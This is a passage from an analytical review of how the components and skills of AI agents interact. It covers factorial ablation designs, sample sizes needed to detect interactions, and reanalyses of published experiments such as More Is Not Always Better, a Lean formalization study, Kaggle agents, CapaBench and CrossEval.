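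The sum test gives too much weight to larger groups. Removing a component loses the dividend of every group that contains it, so the sum of the drops counts a pair's dividend twice and a trio's three times, while the full gain counts each once. The sum test therefore combines all the pair dividends, twice the trio dividends, and so on into a single number.

The number of combinations doubles with each new component, so some researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample. *AgentSHAP* (2025) removes each tool once and then tests random subsets, which takes about 130 tests instead of 256 for eight tools. *MemTrial* (2026) uses eight runs for four factors to estimate the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but gives every subset equal weight. Sampling works in both cases because the goal is an average, but it doesn't work for a dividend, which requires a score for every subset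 of the group.

### How many tasks are enough?

Measuring an interaction takes far more data than measuring a single score. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, its score has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.25/n when success is near 50%. An interaction combines four scores, and their variances add up to 1/n. Its standard error is therefore 1/√n, or 10 percentage points with 100 tasks in each condition and 5 points with 400.

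With 100 tasks per condition, an estimated interaction of +15 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +35. The true interaction has to be about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. That requires about 350 tasks per condition for an interaction of 15 points and over 3,100 for one of 5 points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, enough to detect an interaction of about 12.5 points if the four scores are independent.

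Gelman's later post (2023) explains the "16 times" in the title. Estimating the average effect of one component means comparing two halves of the data, while estimating an interaction means comparing four quarters, which doubles the standard error. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, it takes 4² = 16 times as much data to detect equally reliably. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. The factor falls to 4 if the interaction is as large as the average effect, and to 1 if it is twice as large.

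Small studies can also lead researchers to mistakenly infer an interaction because one effect is significant and another is not. For example, planning may have a significant effect for agents with memory but not for agents without it, even though the two effects barely differ. The researcher has to test the difference between the two effects directly. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many underpowered studies report interactions.

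Running the same tasks in every condition makes interactions easier to detect, because some tasks are hard for every version of an agent and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the difference between two scores on the same questions typically has about the same standard error as a single score. With separate questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 times as large. With 100 tasks, the standard error of an interaction falls from 10 points to about 7 if every pair of the four conditions is correlated this strongly.

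Repeating each task several times also helps, because Wang found that the randomness of a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, researchers can tell apart two models that score around 50% if the scores differ by at least 11 points when unpaired, 8 when paired, and 2 to 4 when the researchers also average many answers to each question. But repeating tasks doesn't make up for choosing too narrow a range of them.

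The simplest way to use this pairing is to calculate the interaction for each task and then average the results. Their spread across tasks gives the standard error. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by resampling should keep all the runs of a task together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. That paper also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

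The tasks have to match in content as well as in name. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned comparison in which one version of an agent received an altered copy of the code and the other received the original. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid, even though the task labels matched.

Testing many interactions at once also makes false positives more likely. Five components form 10 pairs and 26 groups of two or more. If none of them interacted, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" interaction 40% of the time, and 26 tests would do so 74% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten pairs is tested at the 0.5% level. An experiment then needs about 70% more tasks to have the same chance of detecting a real interaction. Choosing one or two pairs in advance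 avoids most of this increase.

### Varying an ability instead of a component

All these designs also work when the experimenter varies the strength of an ability, for example by comparing weak planning with strong planning. One way to do this is to change the model behind a single module. Yang and colleagues divided an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, all run on Llama 3 8B, a small model. They then replaced Llama with the model under test in every combination of modules. The baseline is therefore an agent that plans badly, which suits the question about abilities better than an agent with no planning instruction. Changing the model doesn't fully separate the abilities, though, because a strong planner may do some of the reasoning in its plan. Two modules that run on the same model may also use each other's output better, which would look like complementarity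 between the abilities.

An experimenter could also compare an agent that follows its own plans with one that receives correct plans written by people, each with and without memory. If memory adds less when the agent receives a correct plan, memory and planning are substitutes over that range. The supplied plans should contain only steps. If a plan for fixing a bug also names the faulty file, the agent no longer needs its search tools to find it, and any change in the tools' value reflects the leaked answer rather than better planning.

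Experimenters can also make an ability worse by injecting errors. Dong and colleagues collected 177,700 results returned by tools, of which 24,510 were errors. They sorted the errors into eight families and inserted similar ones at random into their training environments. They did this to train a model, but the same technique could be used for measurement. The experimenter would set the error rate to, say, 0%, 10% and 30%, and test the agent with and without self-correction at each level. If self-correction helps more as the tools get worse, it substitutes for reliable tools. With three levels of self-correction as well, the experimenter could also apply the double-cancellation test, which does not depend on the scale.

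Targeted training changes the model itself. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on a simulated delivery job, then tested it in several scaffolds. Training raised hourly profit from −3.07 to 5.80 in the basic scaffold, and from 2.90 to 4.03 in a scaffold with added components for reasoning and memory. The interaction is the difference between the second gain and the first, 1.13 − 8.87 = −7.74, so the training and the added components look like strong substitutes.

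Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model had adapted to its training inputs and had not learned to use the new ones. When they trained it with regular summaries of its own history, which resemble the contents of a memory component, the gain in the fuller scaffold rose from 1.13 to 4.17. Unfamiliar inputs therefore probably caused part of the apparent substitution. Training aimed at one ability can also improve others, so researchers should test each ability separately before and after training.

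### Differences that look like interactions

Adding a component usually changes more than the ability it represents, and these side effects can imitate an interaction:

- **Answer format.** In *More Is Not Always Better*, the tool component also contains the command for submitting an answer. Agents without it score close to zero whatever else they have, so other components can seem to need tools when they really need a way to answer.
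- **Prompt length and order.** Each component adds text to the prompt. The same study replaced components with meaningless padding of equal length and found much lower scores, between 0.02 and 0.03. That shows padding is no substitute for components. To test whether length itself does harm, the researcher would have to add padding to an agent that already has tools. Order matters too: for planning with tools, the best order of instructions scored 62% higher than the worst.
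- **Token and step budgets.** Components that share a fixed budget compete for it. *More Is Not Always Better* allowed only four steps per question, which may be too few for planning or memory to pay off.
- **Extra attempts.** Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and each of two components merely gives it another independent try. Its success rate is 50% with neither, 75% with one and 87.5% with both. The interaction is −12.5 points, although neither component affects how the other works.
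- **Shared parts.** In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, the final check and the validator run the same program, so some overlap between them is built in.
- **Leaked answers.** An early version of the memory sheet in that project contained file names from 13 of the 17 validation tasks. The researchers then added an automatic check for such leaks.

An agent may also never use a component. Jarmak describes a task on which an agent took 41 turns without calling the tool under test, and recommends excluding such tasks by a rule fixed before anyone sees the results. This rule makes sense when measuring one tool, but it can hide an interaction. If memory helps by reminding the agent to use the tool, then dropping the tasks where the agent forgot removes the effect the experiment was meant to find.

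### When is one factor at a time enough?

Jarmak accepts that factorial experiments can estimate interactions when the budget allows, but argues that one-factor comparisons are "usually enough to find the first unsupported attribution". This argument concerns whether a component deserves the credit its developers give it. For example, if a team credits its memory system with a 10-point gain but removing the memory changes nothing, the team can withdraw the claim after one comparison.

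The argument does not extend to whether abilities compound. Jarmak points out that an ablation result holds only for the configuration from which the component was removed. If retrieval helps only when a summariser shortens its output, a researcher cannot discover this by removing retrieval from the full system, and has to test the other combinations.

Factorial designs test more combinations of components, but they don't necessarily need more runs. Suppose a team has five components and can do 3,200 runs, with success rates near 50%. If it divides them among seven conditions (the full system, five removals and the bare system), each gets about 457 runs, and the sum test has a standard error of about 11 points. If it divides them among all 32 combinations, it can estimate the average interaction of each of the ten pairs with a standard error of about 3.5 points, because every run contributes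 to every estimate. The standard error is still 10 points for a pair's interaction in one particular setting of the other three components.

One-factor comparisons still have an advantage when each condition takes substantial resources to set up. A full factorial experiment on the four parts of Agent-Reflex that Dong and colleagues removed would require 16 separately trained models. A team can instead start with single removals and the bare system, then run the missing combinations for the pairs it most suspects of interacting. It should include pairs where removing either part alone doesn't reduce performance, since those parts may be substitutes.

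## What have experiments that test every combination found?

Few researchers have tested every combination of an agent's components. The interactions they found are mostly negative or too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest negative interaction is between two components that substitute for each other in an agent that translates mathematics into computer-checkable code. Two studies report that some components strengthen each other, but their published scores give little support for this.

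### Five components on short questions

Ming Liu of Amazon tested the most combinations in *More Is Not Always Better*, covering all 32 subsets of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu used two benchmarks, HotpotQA, which asks factual questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia article, and GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths word problems. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B. Liu repeated the HotpotQA experiment with the 70-billion-parameter version and tried a few combinations on two small Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5. All of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

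Each combination answered 100 questions, in most cases with a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). For the 8B model on HotpotQA, Liu repeated some combinations with ten seeds. These are the most useful scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Components | 8B, one seed | 8B, ten-seed mean | 70B, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | – | 0.101 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | – | 0.079 |
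| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tools, structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| Tools, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 |

Tools matter far more than any other component. The 8B model scored between 0.142 and 0.284 on HotpotQA with tools, and never above 0.099 without them. The Shapley value of tools, their average contribution over all orders of adding the components, is 0.177. This is 70% of the total across components, counting negative values as positive, and on GSM8K the share is 55%. Part of this effect is an artefact, because agents without the tool component also lack the command for submitting an answer. For the same reason, the 16 combinations without tools are of little use for studying interactions.

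Liu also reports that the full set of five components never beats the best smaller set. On GSM8K, the 8B model solved 43% of problems with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but 24% with all five components. On HotpotQA, tools alone scored 0.233 over ten seeds, 32% higher than the full set's 0.177. For the 70B model, the best set scored 0.441, 19% higher than the full set's 0.372, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five, which Liu counts as a tie.

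This comparison favors the smaller sets. There are 31 of them, and the scores of tool-using combinations typically varied by about 0.04 from seed to seed, so one of the 31 would often beat the full set by luck. The ten-seed result is more reliable. Liu chose the tools-only set based on the first seed, but the difference is still just significant without that seed (p = 0.046).

Even where the full set really is worse, the components may not be interacting. Liu uses the term "cross-component interference" whenever adding a component lowers the score, but a component whose effect is exactly additive can also lower it. Planning cut the bare 8B agent's score from 0.047 to 0.010, even though there were no other components for it to interfere with. If a component lowers the score in every combination, an additive model also predicts that the best set leaves it out.

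### Does a model without interactions fit best?

Liu tested for interactions more directly by fitting two regressions to the 32 scores of the 8B model on HotpotQA. The first gives each component one fixed effect. Its R², the share of the variation in scores it accounts for, is 0.916. The second adds a coefficient for each of the ten pairs of components, which raises R² only to 0.937. On predictions of scores left out of the fitting, R² falls to 0.872 for the first regression and 0.748 for the second. Liu concludes that the effects are "primarily additive" and that developers can assess each component independently.

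The high R² of 0.916 comes mostly from tools. On the published scores, a regression using only whether the agent has tools reaches an R² of 0.86. The separate effects of planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection account for another 5% of the variation, which is less than the roughly 8% left for interactions and noise. The high R² is therefore compatible with strong interactions among those four components.

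The comparison between the two regressions also has little power, because the second fits 16 coefficients to 32 noisy scores. Liu compares them with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra coefficients, and finds a difference of 25 points in favor of the simpler one. The penalty for ten extra coefficients on 32 scores is 10 × ln 32, or about 35 points, and the better fit offset only about 9 of those. The pair terms would have had to raise R² to about 0.97 for the two regressions to tie. The result shows that the data cannot support ten more coefficients, but it does not establish that all ten are zero.

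If scores vary independently by about 0.04, each pair coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Even the largest coefficient, +0.031 for structured reasoning and reflection, is then within about 1.5 standard errors of zero. A pair interaction would have to be about 0.06 to 0.08 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is a quarter to a third of what the agent scores with tools alone.

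Elsewhere in the paper, Liu argues that interactions matter a great deal. If components only had diminishing returns, the gain from adding a component would never be larger in a bigger set than in a smaller one. It was larger in 183 of 325 comparisons, or 56%. But if the components were additive, measurement noise alone would make it larger in about half of the comparisons, which is within the 95% interval of 43% to 66%. In 18 of the 20 most extreme cases, a component that hurt a small set helped a larger one, but none of the 20 is individually significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

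The paper also warns against adding components one at a time, claiming that on GSM8K this method would stop at tools alone, at 22%, because adding any one other component lowers the score. This contradicts its own results, in which adding reflection to tools raises the score to 33% and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result.

### Tools, reflection and model size

The most striking interaction in these data is between tools and reflection. With the other three components off, it is

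0.212 − 0.284 − 0.050 + 0.047 = −0.075

for the 8B model and

0.441 − 0.369 − 0.079 + 0.101 = +0.094

for the 70B model. Taken at face value, the two components are substitutes in the small model and complements in the large one. Liu notes that adding reflection to tools hurts the first and helps the second, and suggests that a larger model has the capacity to make components work together.

Both figures come from one seed and 100 short questions. Noise of 0.04 in each of the two tool-using scores alone would give each interaction a standard error of nearly 0.06, so neither is clearly different from zero. When the two tool-using scores are averaged over ten seeds, the 8B figure shrinks from −0.075 to −0.043. The 70B model has no repeat runs.

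The interaction between tools and reflection also depends on the other components. Planning, memory and structured reasoning can be on or off in eight combinations, each with its own two-by-two table for tools and reflection. Across these tables, the interaction ranges from −0.075 to +0.099 for the 8B model, with an average of +0.003, and from −0.070 to +0.094 for the 70B model, with an average of +0.011. The change of sign with model size appears when the other three components are off, but nearly disappears on average.

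The paper's main candidate for compounding is a three-way synergy among tools, structured reasoning and reflection in the 8B model. Its Harsanyi dividend, the part of the effect that no single component or pair explains, is +0.175. The 95% interval (0.004 to 0.352) barely excludes zero, and Liu calls the finding exploratory. The estimate may also be too high because it is the largest interaction in the data, and the largest of many noisy estimates usually overstates the true effect.

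Replacing the four tool-using scores with their ten-seed means lowers the dividend to +0.093, about half the original figure. Roughly half of what remains comes from tool-free scores that are still based on one seed. The same calculation for the 70B model gives −0.054, and on GSM8K the dividend is close to zero.

Rewording the prompts can also change which combinations do best. Liu wrote three versions of the component instructions with the same meaning. Tools alone beat the full set in all three, but the rankings of six combinations agreed only weakly between versions (correlations of 0.14 to 0.49). An interaction measured with a single wording may therefore be caused by that wording rather than by the components.

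### Compiler feedback and search

A second factorial experiment gives firmer results, because it tested each combination on 400 tasks. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, an agent running on GPT-5.2 translated the statements of graduate-level theorems into Lean, without proving them. Its three possible aids were a specialised translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler, and search tools for mathematical definitions. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and a language model judged that it kept the meaning. A Lean expert agreed on 135 of 138 accepted translations.

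| Aids | Compiled | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 26.25% | 19.75% |
| Translator | 30.25% | 24.50% |
| Search | 45.50% | 33.00% |
| Translator, search | 50.00% | 36.00% |
| Feedback | 91.50% | 61.25% |
| Feedback, translator | 93.50% | 58.75% |
| Feedback, search | 87.25% | 62.00% |
| All three | 89.50% | 60.50% |

On average across the settings of the other aids, feedback raised the share of faithful translations by 32.3 points, search by 6.8 and the translator by 0.9. The estimated interaction was −11.1 points between feedback and search, −5.9 between feedback and the translator, and about zero between search and the translator.

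The negative interaction between feedback and search does not depend on the choice of scale. Without the translator, it is

62.00 − 61.25 − 33.00 + 19.75 = −12.5 points.

In log-odds, the same four scores give an interaction of 0.49 − 0.46 + 0.71 − 1.40 = −0.66. Each figure is close to three standard errors from zero. The interaction is also negative on the logarithm of the success rate (−0.50), and the joint score is 5.6 points below the prediction of Bliss's rule for independent action. The two aids are substitutes on all four measures.

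One weakness of this calculation is that the agent with no aids made only one attempt, while the others could work in steps. The four combinations that include the translator avoid this problem because all are full agent runs. They give an interaction of −9.75 points, or −0.48 in log-odds, each about two standard errors from zero. The interaction is also negative in all four branches of mathematics that the theorems came from, ranging from −5.5 points in complex analysis to −13.5 in algebra.

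The agent's behavior fits this explanation. On the 384 theorems with complete records, it ran the compiler 1,496 times when it had feedback but no search. When it had both, it ran the compiler 1,050 times and searched 1,726 times. It was using searches to find what it would otherwise have learned from error messages. The two tools overlap partly because both draw on the same installation of Lean and its mathematical library, so an agent whose search tool reached independent sources might show a different pattern.

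A ceiling on scores could also produce a negative interaction. All four combinations with feedback scored between 58.75% and 62%, and agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached close to the same level. Perhaps the remaining theorems were too hard or the judge was too strict for search to add much.

The compile rates suggest that a ceiling is not the whole explanation. Without feedback, search raised the share of translations that compiled by almost 20 points. With feedback, search lowered that share by about 4 points, both with and without the translator. Each drop is about two standard errors, and the average drop is nearly three of its own standard errors. A ceiling could eliminate the gain from search, but it could not turn that gain into a loss. This reversal is a crossover interaction, which no order-preserving change of scale can remove. Searches may have used up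 steps that the agent would otherwise have spent compiling and repairing its code.

The sum test, which compares the drops from removing each aid with the total gain, also suggests that the aids are substitutes. Removing feedback from the full agent lowers its score by 24.5 points and removing search lowers it by 1.75, while removing the translator raises it by 1.5. The drops add up to 24.75 points, far less than the total gain of 40.75. If the three separate gains (41.5, 13.25 and 4.75 points) added up, the full agent would translate 79.25% of the theorems faithfully, but it translated 60.5%.

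### Agents that build machine-learning models

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, used longer tasks than answering a question in four steps or translating a theorem. Its agents had up to 24 hours for each competition they entered on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The researchers ran the agents on 75 past competitions and 25 live ones, three times each, and completed 4,016 runs. Every agent used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

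*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* used as its baseline a single agent that could look up documentation and similar solutions, and that wrote, ran and revised code for up to ten rounds. The agent won a medal in 52.4% of the past competitions. Limiting it to one round had by far the largest effect, lowering the medal rate to 18.7%. Removing its access to documentation and past solutions lowered the baseline rate by 11.2 points, and dividing the work among three specialised agents lowered it by 8.3 points. A structured memory raised the rate by 1.4 points and explicit planning by 0.7, but neither gain was significant. The paper attributes the value of repeated rounds mostly to the repair of buggy first drafts.

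The study tested 16 chosen configurations rather than every combination of its five components. But eight of them form a full factorial experiment on three components: multiple agents, memory and planning. The researchers used these to estimate interactions, in percentage points of the medal rate:

| Added to the baseline | Sum of separate effects | Actual effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
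| Multiple agents, memory | −6.9 | −7.4 | −0.5 |
| Multiple agents, planning | −7.6 | −7.8 | −0.2 |
| Memory, planning | +2.1 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| All three | −6.2 | −9.6 | −3.4 |

The paper finds only the last interaction significant (p = 0.008) and calls it negative synergy. This interaction combines those of all three pairs with that of the trio. The pairs account for −2.2 points and the trio itself for the other −1.2. The live competitions, which are scored by percentile rank instead of medals, give a similar result of −3.0 for all three components together. Because most of these scores are near 50%, switching from percentage points to log-odds would make little difference.

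The paper probably overstates how precisely it measured these effects. Its test for memory implies a standard error below 1 point, but a medal rate based on 225 runs has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two such rates could be as precise as the paper implies only if almost exactly the same runs won medals in both conditions. The detailed list of configurations also includes two with identical settings (multiple agents with memory and planning), yet one won medals in 43.1% of competitions and the other in 38.7%. Either chance alone produced this 4.4-point gap, which is larger than the one significant interaction, or the list omits a difference that made the second configuration worse.

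The study also leaves open how its most important component, repeated rounds, interacts with the others. The researchers never gave the one-round agent memory, planning or colleagues, though they tried some of these with three or five rounds. Planning lowered the medal rate by 1.6 points with three rounds and raised it by 0.7 with ten. Memory lowered it by 0.8 points with five rounds and raised it by 1.4 with ten. If these differences were real, planning and memory would complement repeated rounds, but the differences are too small to tell.

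One of the failures shows how a component can hurt results even when the ability it represents is sound. In a team of agents, the agent exploring the data saved its analysis under one filename, and the agent writing the code looked for a different one. The second agent spent two and a half hours repeating the exploration and never saw a warning about unbalanced data. Mismatched filenames occurred in 12% of the multi-agent runs. The measured harm from dividing the work therefore includes the effects of faulty handovers that stricter software might prevent.

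### Replacing the model behind each module

The experiments described so far switched components on and off. In their benchmark CapaBench, Yang and colleagues came closer to varying abilities by replacing the model behind an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. In a follow-up, *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues named the method ShapleyFlow and used it to choose a model for each module. They tested nine models on seven kinds of task, trying all 16 ways to divide the four modules between the tested model and the baseline, Llama 3 8B.

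A module's value depends heavily on the task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the baseline in the maths tasks, the action module had a Shapley value of 44 points and the reasoning module 13. In tasks that required commands to an operating system, the values were 46 points for reasoning and 7 for action. The reflection module contributed little in almost all tasks.

CapaBench only averages over interactions, because the results are Shapley values. The follow-up goes further and claims that reasoning and action have the strongest positive synergy in maths and theorem proving, but it gives no figures for this or any other pair. It does print all 16 scores for one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems, and these allow a check. There are four two-by-two tables for reasoning and action, one for each setting of planning and reflection:

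| Other modules upgraded | Neither | Reasoning | Action | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 38.0% | 58.8% | 69.6% | −5.6 |
| Planning | 18.4% | 42.0% | 63.2% | 78.0% | −8.8 |
| Reflection | 21.6% | 38.8% | 62.0% | 80.0% | +0.8 |
| Planning, reflection | 21.2% | 41.6% | 64.8% | 84.4% | −0.8 |

The average interaction is −3.6 points, the lowest of the six pairs of modules, or −0.15 in log-odds. Action and reflection have the highest average, +4.6 points, although Yang and colleagues describe interactions with reflection as weak or inconsistent. The standard error is about 3 points, so none of the six averages differs reliably from zero. Reasoning and action each produce large gains on their own, so combinations that contain both score well even without synergy, which may explain the claim.

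The four modules together look slightly superadditive. The drops in score from switching each module alone back to the baseline model add up to 73.2 points, while the joint gain from all four is 62.8. But the difference of 10.4 points is only about one standard error, if the errors in the scores are independent.

The choice of models offers another test. For each kind of task, Yang and colleagues gave every module the model with the highest Shapley value for it, then ran the resulting mixture. If the modules were additive, the mixture's gain over the baseline would equal the sum of those four values. In percentage points, the results are:

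| Task | Sum of the highest Shapley values | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 36.3 | 17.0 |
| Navigation planning | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| Ticket ordering | 75.9 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 78.1 | 65.8 |
| Operating system | 64.4 | 59.8 |
| Theorem proving | 81.1 | 81.3 |

In five of the other six tasks, the mixture gained less than the sum. In maths it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% that Qwen2.5 32B scored when it ran all four modules itself. The seventh task, robot coordination, can't show a difference between the mixture's gain and the sum, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest value for every module and the two are therefore equal by definition.

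The mixture may fall short because strong modules partly substitute for each other, or because modules work less well with a different model's output. Even without these effects, picking the highest of nine noisy estimates would produce some shortfall, since the highest tends to be too high. The online shopping result, for instance, comes from only 110 tasks. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that adding up Shapley values from different models can badly overstate what a mixture will achieve.

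### Longer tasks and newer models

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested every combination of several components on long tasks with that year's frontier models, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. The Kaggle experiment comes closest in run length, but it tests every combination of only three components, and on only one model.

One of two partial attempts in biomedical research is *Evaluating System Design Choices in Biomedical AI Agents*, a preliminary study of an agent called Biomni. It varied a retriever that selects suitable tools and a critic that reviews the agent's work, testing six settings of the two parts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The best result was 60%, from GPT-4.1 with the retriever and a critic at the end of the run. According to the abstract, the interaction of components can substantially affect reliability, but the abstract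 doesn't estimate the size of any interaction, which can't be calculated from the best score alone. The benchmark also appears to have only 50 tasks. If each task were run once and success rates were near 50%, the estimate of an interaction would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

The other attempt used long tasks and recent models but varied only one factor. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) asked agents to reach the findings of 25 biomedical studies by locating and analysing public data. The studies appeared between July and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. Eight models attempted every task with and without access to data and tools, and access raised the pass rate by 47 points on average. Because data and tools were always provided together, we cannot tell how much either would add alone or whether they interact. The best model passed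 94.7% of the tasks with full access, so a factorial version would also need harder tasks to leave room for scores to rise.

The computing time required is one likely reason for the gap. The Kaggle study attempted 4,800 runs and used about 240,000 GPU hours. Testing all 32 combinations of its five components on the same competitions, with the same three repeats, would have taken 9,600 runs and roughly half a million GPU hours. Testing all four combinations of just two components would have taken 1,200 runs, a quarter of what the study attempted.

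## When a task needs several skills at once, does the weakest one decide?

A weak skill usually limits performance on a task that needs it, but it rarely determines the result alone. Several weaknesses together tend to lower performance more than the worst one does by itself, and a model can master each skill separately yet fail when a task combines them. Component experiments mostly leave the model's own skills unchanged, so the evidence comes from studies that test skills separately and together, or that train them one at a time.

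### Four rules for combining skills

Suppose fixing a bug takes two skills, finding the fault and repairing it, and an agent's success rates at them are *a* and *b*. The simplest rule for combining these rates is a weighted sum. With equal weights, this is the average, (a + b)/2, and a gain in one skill raises the result by the same amount whatever the level of the other.

The second rule is the product, ab. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) uses this rule and is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, production takes many tasks, and a mistake in any of them reduces the value of the finished good. A better worker is therefore worth more in a team of other good workers.

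The third rule is the minimum, min(a, b), under which improving the stronger skill achieves nothing. The fourth is the constant-elasticity function,

Y = [(a^ρ + b^ρ) / 2]^(1/ρ),

where ρ sets how easily one skill can make up for the other. (Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ).) The function equals the average at ρ = 1 and approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity. Near ρ = 0 it becomes √(ab), the square root of the product.

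In this invented example, training raises the agent's success at finding faults from 40% to 80% and at repairing them from 60% to 90%:

| Rule | Neither improved | Finding improved | Repairing improved | Both improved | Interaction in points | Interaction in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 70% | 65% | 85% | 0 | −0.07 |
| Constant elasticity, ρ = −1 | 48% | 69% | 55% | 85% | +9 | +0.07 |
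| Product | 24% | 48% | 36% | 72% | +12 | 0 |
| Minimum | 40% | 60% | 40% | 80% | +20 | +0.29 |

Under the product rule, as in the earlier example of two-stage bug fixing, the skills are complements in percentage points but don't interact on a logarithmic scale. If the minimum rule holds instead, better repairing doesn't raise the score while finding, the weaker skill, stays at 40%, and this is true on any order-preserving scale. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two rules by improving the stronger skill and checking whether the score rises.

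All four rules suit skills that a task needs together. When ρ is at most 1, none of them can produce a negative interaction in percentage points, so they can't describe alternative ways of reaching the same goal, such as compiler feedback and search in the Lean experiment.

Educational testing makes a similar distinction. In a *compensatory* model, the log-odds of a correct answer are a weighted sum of the student's skills, so strong algebra can offset weak reading. In a common *non-compensatory* model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances that each skill completes its part of the question. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI and warns that a simple average of abilities can overstate general competence when a basic ability is weak.

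### CrossEval

*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared single and combined skills directly. Its benchmark, CrossEval, has 100 prompts for each of seven skills (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and handling long texts) and 100 for each of seven pairs of them. GPT-4o graded the answers on a five-point scale, using three answers that experts had already rated as a guide. The reported scores are averages of these grades, converted to a scale from 1 to 100. The 17 models tested all date from 2024 and are now far behind the frontier.

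In 58 cases, a model's scores on two individual skills differed by more than 3 points. Its score on tasks that needed both skills was lower than either individual score in 38 of those cases. In the other 20, it fell between the two but closer to the lower one. The researchers call this pattern the "Law of the Weakest Link".

They then tried to strengthen one skill at a time in two models. Over 100 rounds, they refined a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to improve the chosen skill. These are the results for reasoning about images:

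| Model | Added prompt | Reasoning | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 56.8 | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Reasoning | 59.7 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Images | 55.5 | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 63.3 | 56.8 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reasoning | 66.7 | 62.5 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Images | 59.9 | 63.0 | 51.6 |

Haiku followed the weakest-link pattern. Its combined score rose by 4.6 points when its weaker skill, image recognition, improved by 3.7, and fell when only reasoning improved. Gemini didn't follow the pattern, because its combined score stayed flat even when the lower of its two skill scores rose. The image prompt raised its image score by 6.2 points and lowered its reasoning score by about 3, so the lower score went from 56.8 (image recognition) to 59.9 (reasoning).

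In 10 of 18 cases across both models and three pairs of skills, one skill rose while the other fell. The combined score moved with the weaker skill in nine of those 10. This suggests that the weaker skill decides the combined score, but many of the changes are small. If ratings vary by about one point from prompt to prompt, a score based on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The researchers also refined the added prompts using CrossEval's results, and each added prompt affected more than just the skill it was meant to improve.

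### Are the combined prompts just harder?

Additive skills could produce the same pattern if the combined prompts were harder. Suppose a model scores 66 on one skill and 72 on another. The average rule predicts 69 for the pair, but if harder prompts lower the score by 7 points, the model scores 62, which is below both. A modest difference in difficulty would often be enough, because the two skills were less than 8 points apart in 42 of the 58 cases. Zhong and colleagues aimed for the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts in every category, but people had to judge what counted as hard in each.

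Two of the pairs allow a fairer comparison because their prompts are Spanish translations of the English prompts for reasoning and for image recognition. Averaged over all the models tested, the published scores are 1.3 points below the score for the weaker skill for Spanish with reasoning, and 0.6 points below for Spanish with images. For coding with long texts, which used new prompts, they are 8.9 points below.

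When difficulty is held roughly steady, the combined score stays close to the score for the weaker skill. But translation may be a special case. A model that knows enough Spanish to understand a question gains little from knowing more, so its reasoning ability determines the score.

CrossEval also can't distinguish a minimum rule from a product rule. If a task requires success at two parts, the joint success rate can't exceed the lower of the two separate rates. With separate rates of 60% and 90%, the joint rate must lie between 50% and 60%. It is 54% if the two successes are independent, and 60% only if the weaker skill also fails on every task where the stronger one fails. A product rule therefore predicts a combined score below both single scores, as happened in 38 cases, while a minimum rule predicts a score equal to the lower one.

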